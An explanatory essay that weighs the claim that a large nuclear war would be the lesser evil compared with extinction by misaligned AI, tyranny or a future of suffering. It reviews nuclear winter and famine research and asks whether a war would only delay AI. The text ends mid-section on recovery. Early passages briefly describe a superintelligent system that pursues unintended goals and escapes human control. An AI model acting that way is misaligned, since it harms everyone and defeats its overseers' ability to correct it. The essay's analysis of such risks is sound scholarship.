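# Could nuclear war be the lesser evil? How to assess the claim, and why it is dangerous to reason from

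## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

The lesser-evil claim is that a large nuclear war, though terrible, would be better than some other named outcome, the feared alternative. A large nuclear war here means an exchange of hundreds to thousands of warheads between major nuclear powers. The feared alternative varies with the speaker, but today it is most often extinction caused by artificial intelligence. People who make this version of the claim argue that if AI would certainly kill everyone, a war that leaves survivors is better, because the survivors go on living and can rebuild.

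In that form the claim is hard to fault. On nearly any view that counts each death as a loss, the death of everyone is worse than the death of most people. But the claim is conditional, and a person can accept it while thinking that it has little bearing on the actual world. "Certainly" is also a stronger word than the best-known pessimists chose for their formal statement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. It describes human extinction as the expected outcome, not a certain one, if researchers use anything like today's methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities.

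The danger they have in mind comes from misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether humans control a powerful system, and whether the system behaves in ways that promote human flourishing. People might still be able to stop a system that fails on the second count. The worst case is a superintelligent system that fails on both. The argument does not assume that the system hates humans, since wrong goals and superior ability would be enough.

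### Three versions of the claim

Extinction by AI is the feared alternative in what can be called the AI version. Two other versions replace it with something else.

In the domination version, the feared alternative is permanent tyranny. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" was an early form of it. In the modern form, the fear is that the first country to build superintelligence might gain permanent power over all the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. Some analysts worry that such a system could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its missile submarines, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues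 point out that fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes a similar case, in which China learns that the United States is building superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage and threatens war. A government could therefore act on something like the domination version even if nobody had defended it as philosophy.

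In the suffering version, the feared alternative to nuclear war is a future with more suffering than good. A long future could contain far more lives than the present does, and if most of those lives were miserable, a longer future would be worse. In its strict form, only reducing suffering matters, so an empty world would be no loss. A milder form concerns one particular terrible future, which a war might replace with a better one.

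### Existential catastrophe, expected value and moral constraints

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A tyranny that never ended would count, even if it killed nobody. So would a nuclear war whose survivors never again got beyond subsistence farming. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the other half recovered within two centuries. The term therefore doesn't separate AI from nuclear war, since either could cause an existential catastrophe or fall short of one, depending on what happened afterwards.

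Expected value is a way to compare choices whose results are uncertain. A choice's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Longtermism and shorttermism can disagree on nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a 5% risk that everyone dies with the certainty of killing 5% of people. If the world population is 8 billion, the first option results in 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million, expected deaths. The second results in 400 million certain deaths, so the two options are equal when only people alive now are counted.

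Now suppose that 100 billion more people will be born if humanity survives, and that the killing in the second option does not change that number. The extinction risk then costs 0.05 × 108 billion, or 5.4 billion lives, which is more than thirteen times the 400 million killed in the second option. The whole difference comes from deciding that people who do not yet exist should count (the view called longtermism gives them great weight). The example also assumes that the killing removes the extinction risk completely. According to the post itself, actual policy proposals involve a risk of nuclear war, not a certainty.

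A moral constraint is a rule against certain acts that holds even when breaking it seems to bring better results. Writers on AI also call it a deontological bar. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a 2026 post, quotes an example from the essayist Scott Alexander: would you become a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90% as brutal as your average colleague? The prisoners would suffer less, but many people still feel that the job is off limits. One reason for having such rules, according to a comment under the post, is that they coordinate people with different beliefs and values. For that to work, a rule has to apply even when someone calculates that breaking it would be better. If there is such a constraint against starting wars, a favourable expected-value calculation does not settle whether anyone may start one.

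### Four statements that are easy to confuse

People who argue about the lesser-evil claim often argue about different sentences. Let X stand for the feared alternative:

- War would be a better outcome than X.
- Some risk of war is worth accepting to avoid X.
- We should threaten war to avoid X.
- Someone should start a war.

Only the first is the lesser-evil claim, which ranks two outcomes without recommending either. A Cyprus Mail column, *Long-termism* (2022), has an example with a different X. The columnist judges a designer plague to be worse than an all-out nuclear war, because the plague could in theory wipe out the human race and the war probably could not. No reader would take that as a call for war. In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a similar example from axiology, the part of philosophy that ranks outcomes. Someone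 might say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, and philosophers would not take this as permission to murder old people.

Accepting a risk of nuclear war does not require ranking the war as the lesser evil. A patient may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying under anaesthetic to save her sight without thinking that death is better than blindness. In the same way, a person could accept a small risk of nuclear war to avoid a likely tyranny and still think the war the worse of the two. Nor does the ranking by itself justify accepting the risk, because a risk is worth running only if doing so actually reduces the chance of X. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made both a statement about risk and a ranking in his 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced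 AI*, kept the ranking but replaced extinction with the development of advanced AI. Those are very different claims unless one is sure that advanced AI means extinction.

A threat involves a second party, who has to believe it and respond to it. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is the clearest statement of this kind, though it proposes threatening conventional strikes, not nuclear war. He wants an international treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of supervised datacentres. If a state such as North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacentre, the treaty powers would tell it to shut the site down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear weapon, and he would accept the risk that it might. He also says the plan doesn't require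 breaking the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, a taboo he regards as a great achievement. The force is supposed to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so a threat that led to a strike would have failed in its main purpose.

Threats do fail that way. Yudkowsky himself cites a view that Hitler misread Britain's warnings before invading Poland in 1939. So someone could agree that some risk of war is worth accepting and still reject a particular threat, because it might increase the danger of war without reducing the danger from AI.

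None of this amounts to a call to start a war. Ngo lists several reasons why a person might believe that a war would be better than X and still refuse to endorse one. One is a moral constraint against starting wars. Another is that people may have given a leader the power to start a war only because they trusted the leader not to use it.

### The questions a judge has to answer

If both outcomes are simply assumed, their ranking depends on how bad the war is and what standard of value the speaker uses. Anyone who wants to base a policy on that ranking also has to address the rest of this list.

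1. How bad would the war be? The number of deaths is only part of the answer. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons in indirect effects, such as the collapse of international cooperation or the release of biological weapons.
2. Would the war stop the feared alternative? *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it. If so, it is not enough for a war to stop one country's project. It has to stop everyone's, and the projects have to stay stopped.
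3. How likely is the feared alternative without the war? MIRI expects extinction on the present course. Others give it serious but much lower odds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 figure of a 20% probability of catastrophe. A review in Lawfare of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares finds that the extinction forecast hangs on three open questions, namely how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.
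4. What standard of value decides which outcome is worse? The arithmetic above went from a tie to a thirteenfold difference when future people entered the count. Someone who cares only about suffering would do a different sum altogether.
5. What other options exist? The lesser-evil claim compares two outcomes, and governments have more than two choices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments to halt the race. Even a modest chance of getting such an agreement counts against war, because the war would then have to beat the attempt at a treaty and not just the extinction.
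6. Does a ranking permit an act? This is where moral constraints come in, and no estimate of deaths or probabilities can answer it.

The questions depend on one another. A war severe enough to end AI development for good would also be the kind most likely to prevent recovery. A peaceful agreement that worked would lower the probability of X and so remove much of the reason to consider war.

### The versions depend on opposite facts

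The answer to the first question, how bad the war would be, pushes the versions in different directions.

The AI version of the claim requires that some people survive the war and recover. If the war killed everyone, it would cause the outcome it was supposed to prevent, and sooner. It would be no better if a few scattered groups survived but died out over some generations. But people who rebuild an industrial civilisation can eventually rebuild chip factories too, so the AI version also requires that the survivors not repeat the mistake of building dangerous AI.

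The domination version also requires that the survivors live more freely than they would have under the tyranny, and they might well end up under military rule. The reply to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* mentions the related danger that a war which wrecked the present nuclear powers could undo some of the good features of modern liberal democracy, and that these might not arise again. The milder suffering version has much the same requirement, since it too relies on the survivors to build something better.

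The strict suffering version holds only if nobody survives the war. If people survive and rebuild, the long future that its holder fears still happens after a delay, and the agony of the war is added to it. By the holder's own standard, the war has then made the world worse. The two versions also differ on extinction, which is the catastrophe in the AI version but would be no loss on the strict suffering view if it were painless.

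Evidence that humanity would survive a nuclear war supports the AI version and defeats the strict suffering version. Suppose, for illustration, that a large war had a 1% chance of killing everyone. The 1% risk would weaken the case for the AI version only slightly, but the strict suffering version would fail because the war would have a 99% chance of only adding to the suffering it was supposed to end.

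This matters when someone offers the versions together, as if they were independent reasons for the same conclusion. Someone might say that a nuclear war would be the lesser evil both because AI will kill everyone and because the future holds only misery. They then have to say whether anyone survives the war, because the first reason fails if nobody does and the second fails if some people survive and recover.

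## Estimating what a large nuclear war would do

Most people who have studied the physical effects of a large nuclear war expect some people to survive, but their estimates of the dead range from tens of millions to more than five billion. Much of that gap comes from different estimates of how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere.

### Blast, fallout and broken supply lines

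Heat, blast and the first burst of radiation would kill people near the explosions within minutes or hours. *Plan A*, a 2019 simulation by Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, estimated that the first few hours of a war between NATO and Russia would kill about 34 million people and injure about 57 million, not counting deaths from fallout or hunger. A 2022 famine study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia used a much higher figure of 360 million direct deaths for a war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities.

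The toll depends heavily on how many warheads fall on cities. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies study ordered by Congress, includes four scenarios, the largest with 2,000 warheads. The committee assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile, and it expected most targets to lie outside cities. Such a war would probably kill fewer people directly than Xia's scenario, though a real war might not follow these assumptions.

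Explosions at or near the ground throw up radioactive debris, or fallout, and the most dangerous part comes down within a day. Civil defence planners use a rule of thumb that the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A rate of 1,000 units after one hour becomes 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. People who can stay in a good shelter for that long have a much better chance of surviving. Fallout could kill very large numbers downwind of the targets and cause cancers for decades, but wind spreads it unevenly, and regions far from the fighting would escape lethal doses. Congress left fallout out of the National Academies' task, so their account of the harms is incomplete.

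Survivors would then need water, power, medicine and food from systems the war had broken. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reviews the research for a United Nations panel. Long blackouts are likely. Industry in the countries under attack would collapse, and a shortage of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to any damage from the climate. The world stores only enough food for about nine months. A 2026 study that Jehn cites found that deeper winter frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, by a route earlier researchers had not examined. Deaths of this kind are hard to estimate because they depend on how people behave and what help arrives.

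### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities high in the atmosphere. Scientists first described it in the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first atomic bombs. The chain has five steps:

1. Heat and blast start fires over a wide area. If enough buildings burn at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a rising column of hot air sucks in wind from every side.
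2. The column carries soot upwards. In the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, rain and settling clear most of it in about a week. In the stratosphere above, there is almost no rain. Sunlight also heats the dark particles there, which makes the air around them rise and carries them higher still, and they can stay up for years.
3. The soot blocks sunlight. The land begins to cool within weeks and reaches its coldest two to three years after the war. Rainfall drops, and the heated stratosphere loses ozone, so more ultraviolet light gets through.
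4. Crops get less light, warmth and water, and the growing season shortens. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, adds that fish stocks would suffer too, which limits how far the sea could make up for lost harvests.
5. People starve if food stocks, trade and new sources of food can't fill the gap.

The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 provided a partial test of the second step. Between January and March 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it from 14 to 30 kilometres, in the way nuclear winter researchers had predicted. However, smoke from burning cities has a different mix of black soot and other carbon than wildfire smoke. Some nuclear winter simulations have assumed pure black soot, which rises faster and higher than real smoke.

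Scientists understand some links in the chain better than others. The National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but find much less understanding of how the fires would burn and how societies would respond. Climate scientists don't know how much soot would reach the stratosphere, though if they did, they could say a good deal about the cooling.

The reason is partly arithmetic. The National Academies use a formula in which the emissions from a fire are the product of four terms, and a fifth gives the part that matters for the climate:

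*soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share of the soot that gets high enough*

Published values for most of these terms vary widely. The share of urban fuel that burns is 19% in a well-known 1983 study and 75% in a 1985 study. Fuel per resident ranges from about 3 to 38 tonnes across different parts of Washington, D.C. Burning buildings give off roughly five times as much black soot per kilogram as burning rubbish, which some researchers have used as a stand-in for city fires. The National Academies used the Australian fires to estimate the last term and found that about 28% of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points. If each of the five terms were too high by a factor of two, the result would be too high by a factor of 32.

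It is also uncertain whether a nuclear explosion over a city would start a firestorm. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima caused one. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, possibly because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn. By an old rule, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. One survey of American cities found averages of 14 to 21, though some dense districts exceed the minimum. Many climate studies assume that every explosion over a city starts a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely. But ordinary spreading fires start more easily than firestorms, and Toon's group argues that they may send smoke just as high.

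### The dispute between the climate scientists and Los Alamos

Most of the modern work comes from a small group around Alan Robock and Brian Toon. In 2007 they modelled a regional war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 small warheads. In their model, about 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere cooled the world by 1.25°C on average for several years. If that result is right, a much larger war between major powers would be far worse.

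Jon Reisner, of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, has long doubted the second step of the chain. In *A Preliminary Examination of the Injection of Soot into the Stratosphere* (2015), he accepted that city fires would put a lot of soot into the air, but argued that the effect depends on how much of it reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 he and his colleagues simulated the same regional war and modelled the fire itself. They found that it produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than Robock's group had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter.

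In the 2018 paper, Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height assumed in the earlier studies, and their climate model produced cooling similar to what those studies had found. The two groups therefore largely agree about what the soot would do once it reached that height.

Robock and his colleagues replied that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel. Reisner had used about 10 kilograms per square metre, reasoning that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete. In 2020 a third team, led by Benjamin Wagman, tried that value and found no global effect. When the team made the fires more intense, more smoke reached the upper troposphere and the climate effect grew. This result appears to support Robock's objection, but an earlier test by Reisner counts against it. In 2019 he reran his model with more than 700 kilograms per square metre, which produced a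 firestorm, and still found little soot in the stratosphere.

So fuel can't explain the whole disagreement. The National Academies also point to moisture. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses in the rising smoke, and in recent simulations this adds several kilometres to the height of the plume. Smoke from the firestorm that bombing set off in Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, close to the bottom of the stratosphere. Both findings make it risky to assume that city smoke would stay low. But condensing water also washes soot out, and the committee lists this as a major unknown.

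Neither group's result has had enough independent checking. According to Jehn, nobody has been able to reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because outsiders can't easily get the data and code. Many of the papers on the other side rely on the same few climate simulations. Studies of crops, fisheries and sea ice that all start from Robock's soot estimates don't independently confirm that the soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner's 2018 result also concerns 100 small warheads, so it is weak evidence that thousands of larger ones would be harmless to the climate.

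The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not link its four scenarios to particular outcomes, so its report contains no death toll and no finding in favor of either group. Its main recommendation is that several teams run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the presenters also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

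In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel to study the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN effort since a study in 1988. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report. The 21 members were still holding working sessions in Geneva in September 2026, and the panel has not yet published its conclusions. Its members have different starting points. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes one member, Tomonaga, who hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that another member is an atmospheric scientist from Los Alamos.

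### How many would starve

Xia's 2022 study is the usual source for the claim that a nuclear war could kill five billion people. She and her colleagues took six amounts of soot from earlier work by Robock and Toon's group and ran each through a climate model. They fed the results into models of major crops and of ocean fisheries, then worked out how many calories each country would have. Finally they asked how many people a country could keep alive on a minimum ration of 1,911 calories a day. Everyone beyond that number starves by the end of the second year. Four of the six cases show the pattern:

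| Soot (million tonnes) | War assumed | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | Major powers | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, famine kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of the victims live in countries that took no part in the war. Thirty times as much soot causes only about twenty-one times as many famine deaths, partly because the size of the world's population limits how many people can die.

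The totals from Xia's team depend heavily on three assumptions. The first is the soot estimate, which Los Alamos disputes. The second is that international food trade stops completely, so a country with a surplus sends nothing to its neighbours. The third is that people eat half of the crops now fed to livestock and animals eat the rest. More people would survive if they ate a larger share of the feed, and fewer would if herds were kept at their current size.

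A total halt to the grain trade for two years seems unlikely, because some exporters would want fuel, medicine or machinery in return for their grain. But governments do hoard food under pressure. Jehn compares the likely reaction to the rice crisis of 2007–08, when export bans spread from country to country over a far smaller shock. Other studies he cites find that trade would suffer badly even after a limited war.

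In a 2024 study, Rivers and colleagues assume the opposite, that trade continues and people adapt quickly and on a large scale by moving crops to warmer regions, building simple greenhouses, farming seaweed and growing edible protein from microbes in tanks. Under those conditions, many famine deaths, possibly all, are preventable. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that develops and promotes such foods, contributed to this line of research and to Jehn's overview, so it has some stake in the foods looking workable. Jehn concedes that most of the work so far is modelling, and that almost no research has explored how to keep trade and cooperation going after a nuclear war.

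The two studies make different assumptions about how people would respond. Xia's team models what happens if people do little, and Rivers's team models what might be possible if they do nearly everything right. The outcome of a real war would fall somewhere in between. Rivers's result is hard to rely on because survivors would have to organise seaweed farms and grain shipments while several of the richest countries were in ruins. The 150-million-tonne case also looks extreme, because it puts 4,400 warheads on cities, more than twice the total in the National Academies' largest scenario. But in Xia's model, even 500 warheads on dense cities are enough to starve 2.5 billion people.

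### Would anyone be left?

Extinction needs separate treatment, because a war could kill most of humanity and still leave a great many survivors. Even in Xia's worst case, roughly one billion people are alive after two years. The question here is only whether the direct effects of the war would kill everyone, not whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation.

One reason to expect survivors is that all the explosions in the National Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, and neither blast nor lethal fallout would reach most of the Southern Hemisphere. The whole world would cool, but unevenly. In a simulation published by Robock's group in 2007, 150 million tonnes of soot made summers in much of the north 10 to 30°C colder in the year after the war, compared with about 5°C near the equator, where some farming would still be possible. Parts of the world could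 resume farming at reduced capacity after ten to fifteen years.

Islands have further advantages. In 2023, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations on whether they could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter and on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. New Zealand grows far more food than its people need, and researchers have worked out how frost-resistant crops could help feed it in the cold. Small groups elsewhere could live on stored food for years if they kept control of it, which would give them time to find other sources.

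Humanity would die out only if every one of these refuges failed. If there were ten, each with an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in a thousand. This is the strongest consideration in favour of survival, but the failures would not be independent, because the same cold and loss of imports would hit all ten at once. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand depends on trade for fuel and essential parts, and warned that society there could break down rapidly without preparation. Millions of hungry refugees might also reach the places best able to feed themselves.

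Other weapons are a more serious worry. Governments losing a total war might release engineered diseases, and a pandemic could reach islands that no bombs had hit. The people most exposed to it would already be cold and underfed, with no working hospitals. Estimates based on today's stockpiles also might not hold after a new arms race, since the world has around 12,000 warheads now but had about 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War.

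The models also have gaps. Researchers have not calibrated their crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and the first growth trials are still under way. Most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. People are still finding new ways for such a war to do harm, as the frost study in Jehn's overview shows. These gaps make very small probabilities of extinction hard to trust, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

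### What the numerical estimates measure

Published estimates of the chance of extinction differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because they estimate different probabilities. Some give the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone if it happened. Others give the chance that, over a year or a century, a war both happens and kills everyone, which is bound to be smaller. The lesser-evil claim compares a war that has happened with some other outcome, so the first kind of estimate is the relevant one.

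Luke Oman, one of the scientists behind the 2007 simulation, put the chance that its 150-million-tonne case would end in human extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He knew the climate model well, but this was his own judgement, not a result from the model. It also covers only the nuclear winter, not the effects of other weapons.

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued for years about how likely nuclear war is to cause human extinction. One detailed analysis examined blast, radiation and climate effects and put the chance of extinction from a full-scale war at under 1%. The researcher Carl Shulman put the risk that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%, while warning that a war with several kinds of weapons could be much worse. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* gives a far lower estimate, less than 1 in 100 billion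 a year, by multiplying small probabilities along a chain from the outbreak of war to a collapse of the food supply. An estimate that small is a poor guide to the real risk, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain leaves out something important would matter far more than anything in the calculation.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. This is his own judgment of the evidence, and he says the true risk could easily be three times higher or lower. The estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including extinction, and accounts for the chance that no such war takes place. If a large war had, say, a 10% chance of happening in that century, his estimate would imply a 1% chance that the war would cause an existential catastrophe, and a smaller chance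 that it would directly cause extinction.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group, the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their answers. The median nuclear expert gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction (defined as a fall below 5,000 people) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.074%. The median chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 8% among nuclear experts and 4% among superforecasters.

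Dividing one answer by the other gives a rough idea of what the forecasters thought would happen after a catastrophic war:

- Experts: 0.55% ÷ 8% ≈ 7%
- Superforecasters: 0.074% ÷ 4% ≈ 2%

These figures are higher than almost all estimates from people who worked through the physical effects. The division is crude, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people, and forecasters struggle to distinguish between very small probabilities. But the forecasters may have allowed for pandemics, future arsenals and unknown effects that the physical estimates leave out. It would be a mistake to dismiss their figures just because nobody can spell out the mechanism.

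### A range for deaths and a range for extinction

A defensible estimate of deaths ranges from about 100 million to about 7 billion. The low figure is a judgement for a war that mostly spares cities and sends little soot into the stratosphere. It starts with the Princeton toll for the first hours and allows for later deaths from injuries, fallout and the loss of basic services. The high figure is based on Xia's worst case, in which direct deaths and famine kill 5.7 billion people out of a 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. The same share of today's population is about 7 billion. Where a particular war would fall depends mainly on how many cities burned, how much of their soot reached the stratosphere, and whether countries with food shared it.

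Estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would directly cause human extinction run from about 1 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100. A figure below 1% has the best support for a war fought only with today's nuclear arsenals. The upper end covers wars that also involve engineered diseases or much larger arsenals, and allows for unnoticed errors in the models. Settling the dispute over soot would greatly narrow the range of estimated deaths. It would narrow the extinction range less, because even the worst soot case leaves many people alive, and most of the remaining risk comes from things the climate models don't include.

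## Judging whether the war would prevent the feared outcome or only delay it

The survivors of a large nuclear war, or their descendants, could still build dangerous AI. So the AI version of the lesser-evil claim holds only if the war ends AI development for good, or if it delays development and the survivors use the delay well.

The claim that nuclear war would permanently prevent the feared outcome is hard to defend, because a world where nobody made powerful computers again would never have really recovered. The argument that war would delay the outcome is stronger.

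### The argument that a war would buy time

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for months. The industry that makes them is easy to disrupt. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines used to print the finest circuits. The largest datacentres use as much electricity as a city, and only rich economies can pay for them. The blackouts and industrial collapse after a large nuclear war would probably damage chip production, electricity supplies and rich economies at the same time, and cut off trade between suppliers. Countries short of food would also have little money to spend on AI.

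Chip making also depends on skills that nobody has fully written down. Making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers need years of practice to learn how to keep all of them working. If those engineers died or scattered, the survivors might need a generation to relearn the craft. Nobody has a good estimate of the total delay, but several decades seems plausible for a war that destroyed industry across North America, Europe and East Asia.

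People could use those decades to work out how to make advanced AI safe, or to build institutions that stop anyone from developing it carelessly. Companies and governments are in a hurry now, and a poorer world might have to go more slowly. For someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain on the present course, even a modest chance of avoiding it next time is a large improvement. The delay would be worth something even if extinction eventually came, because the survivors and their children would have lived in the meantime.

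This argument is serious, and the part about hardware is fairly convincing. The rest depends on what else survives besides people and what the survivors do next.

### What the war would leave behind

Knowledge of how to build AI would be very hard to destroy. Copies of the important papers, textbooks and code are stored on computers all over the world, as are many trained models that anyone can download. The survivors would also know that the approach works, which earlier researchers spent decades finding out. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, helped both by spies and by knowing that such a bomb was possible.

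Many chips would survive too, especially in countries that escaped attack. They would wear out eventually, and there might be too few in one place to train a larger model. But people could run existing models on them for years, and might use those models to help rebuild the chip industry.

The length of the delay depends on how much the war destroys. A war that mostly spared cities might hold AI back by only a few years, since the factories or their engineers could survive. To hold it back by a century, a war would have to ruin industry nearly everywhere, which would also make it much harder for the survivors to recover. Anyone who defends nuclear war as a way to stop AI needs a war destructive enough to cause a meaningful delay but not so destructive that it ruins the survivors' prospects, and nobody could count on that result.

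### When a delay lowers the total risk

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, which is useful for thinking about delay. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation. A step risk comes once, when people take a dangerous step such as building the first superintelligent AI.

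Every extra year of living on a flood plain adds to a person's chance of drowning. By contrast, waiting for a single dangerous operation doesn't make the operation itself more dangerous, and may make it safer if surgeons are improving. A patient who lives on a flood plain has to weigh the added risk of drowning against the possibility of a safer operation.

Delaying AI lowers the total risk if each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in other risks. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this chance by about 1 percentage point. For the other risks, he uses Toby Ord's estimates for asteroids and other natural dangers, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics. Together these add about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these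 figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what is good for people, could help humanity get through dangers from other new technologies. A delay might mean facing them without its help. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers add up to about 8% this century, or about 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. That is far below McAleese's estimate that safety research lowers the risk from AI by 1 point a year. But McAleese thinks these other risks might grow, and his inputs are rough guesses. If safety research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.05 points a year, a delay would add more risk than it removed.

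At most, then, the calculation supports a peaceful delay. The risk falls only because researchers are working on the problem. After a nuclear war, many of them would be dead and most of the others would be busy trying to survive. Suppose the war delayed superintelligence by forty years, but safety research took place at its present level in only the last ten. At McAleese's rate, the risk would fall by 10 points, not 40. If the war also wiped out ten years' worth of earlier progress, the risk would not fall at all.

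Research done soon after the war might also be less useful than research done now. As McAleese notes, safety work becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the final one. Survivors with a few old computers would have little to test their ideas on. They could still do theoretical work, but probably few would.

The state risks would change too. Ord's estimates are for a world with working hospitals, ample food stores and some international cooperation. Survivors with none of these would be more exposed to the next pandemic or bad harvest. They might also live next to enemies who still had nuclear weapons, in which case every year of delay would carry some chance of a second war.

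A defender could reply that the war would also stop the development of more capable AI, so safety research would not lose ground to it. That is a fair point, but it only puts the survivors back where people were before the war. If they later did the same mixture of careful and careless work, they would face about the same risk when they reached the same step. The extra years would help only if people used them better than they were using the years before the war.

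### Whether the survivors could rebuild

The best-known work on this, by Luisa Rodriguez in 2020, treats survival and recovery as separate questions. She asked how likely a collapse of civilisation was to lead to human extinction within a few decades. She considered three catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The last also included wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change, and would leave only about 800,000 people alive. She thought extinction was very unlikely in the first two cases and unlikely in the third, partly because far fewer people would share the remaining food and supplies, which would give them time to learn to farm.

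That does not tell us whether they would ever have factories again. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill says he thinks humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. One of his examples of quick rebuilding is Hiroshima, which by the late 1950s had more inhabitants than before the war. This is limited evidence, because Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. After a large nuclear war, many regions would need help at once and few could give it.

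Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* covers the same ground. Four things matter most for recovery.

**Population.** Even in the worst famine model, about a billion people are alive two years after the war. That is roughly the world's population in 1800, when the industrial revolution was already under way in Britain. A small population would slow recovery much more if only 1% of people survived. Those 80 million people would need about 250 years to reach a billion again if their population grew by 1% a year, or about 130 years at 2%.

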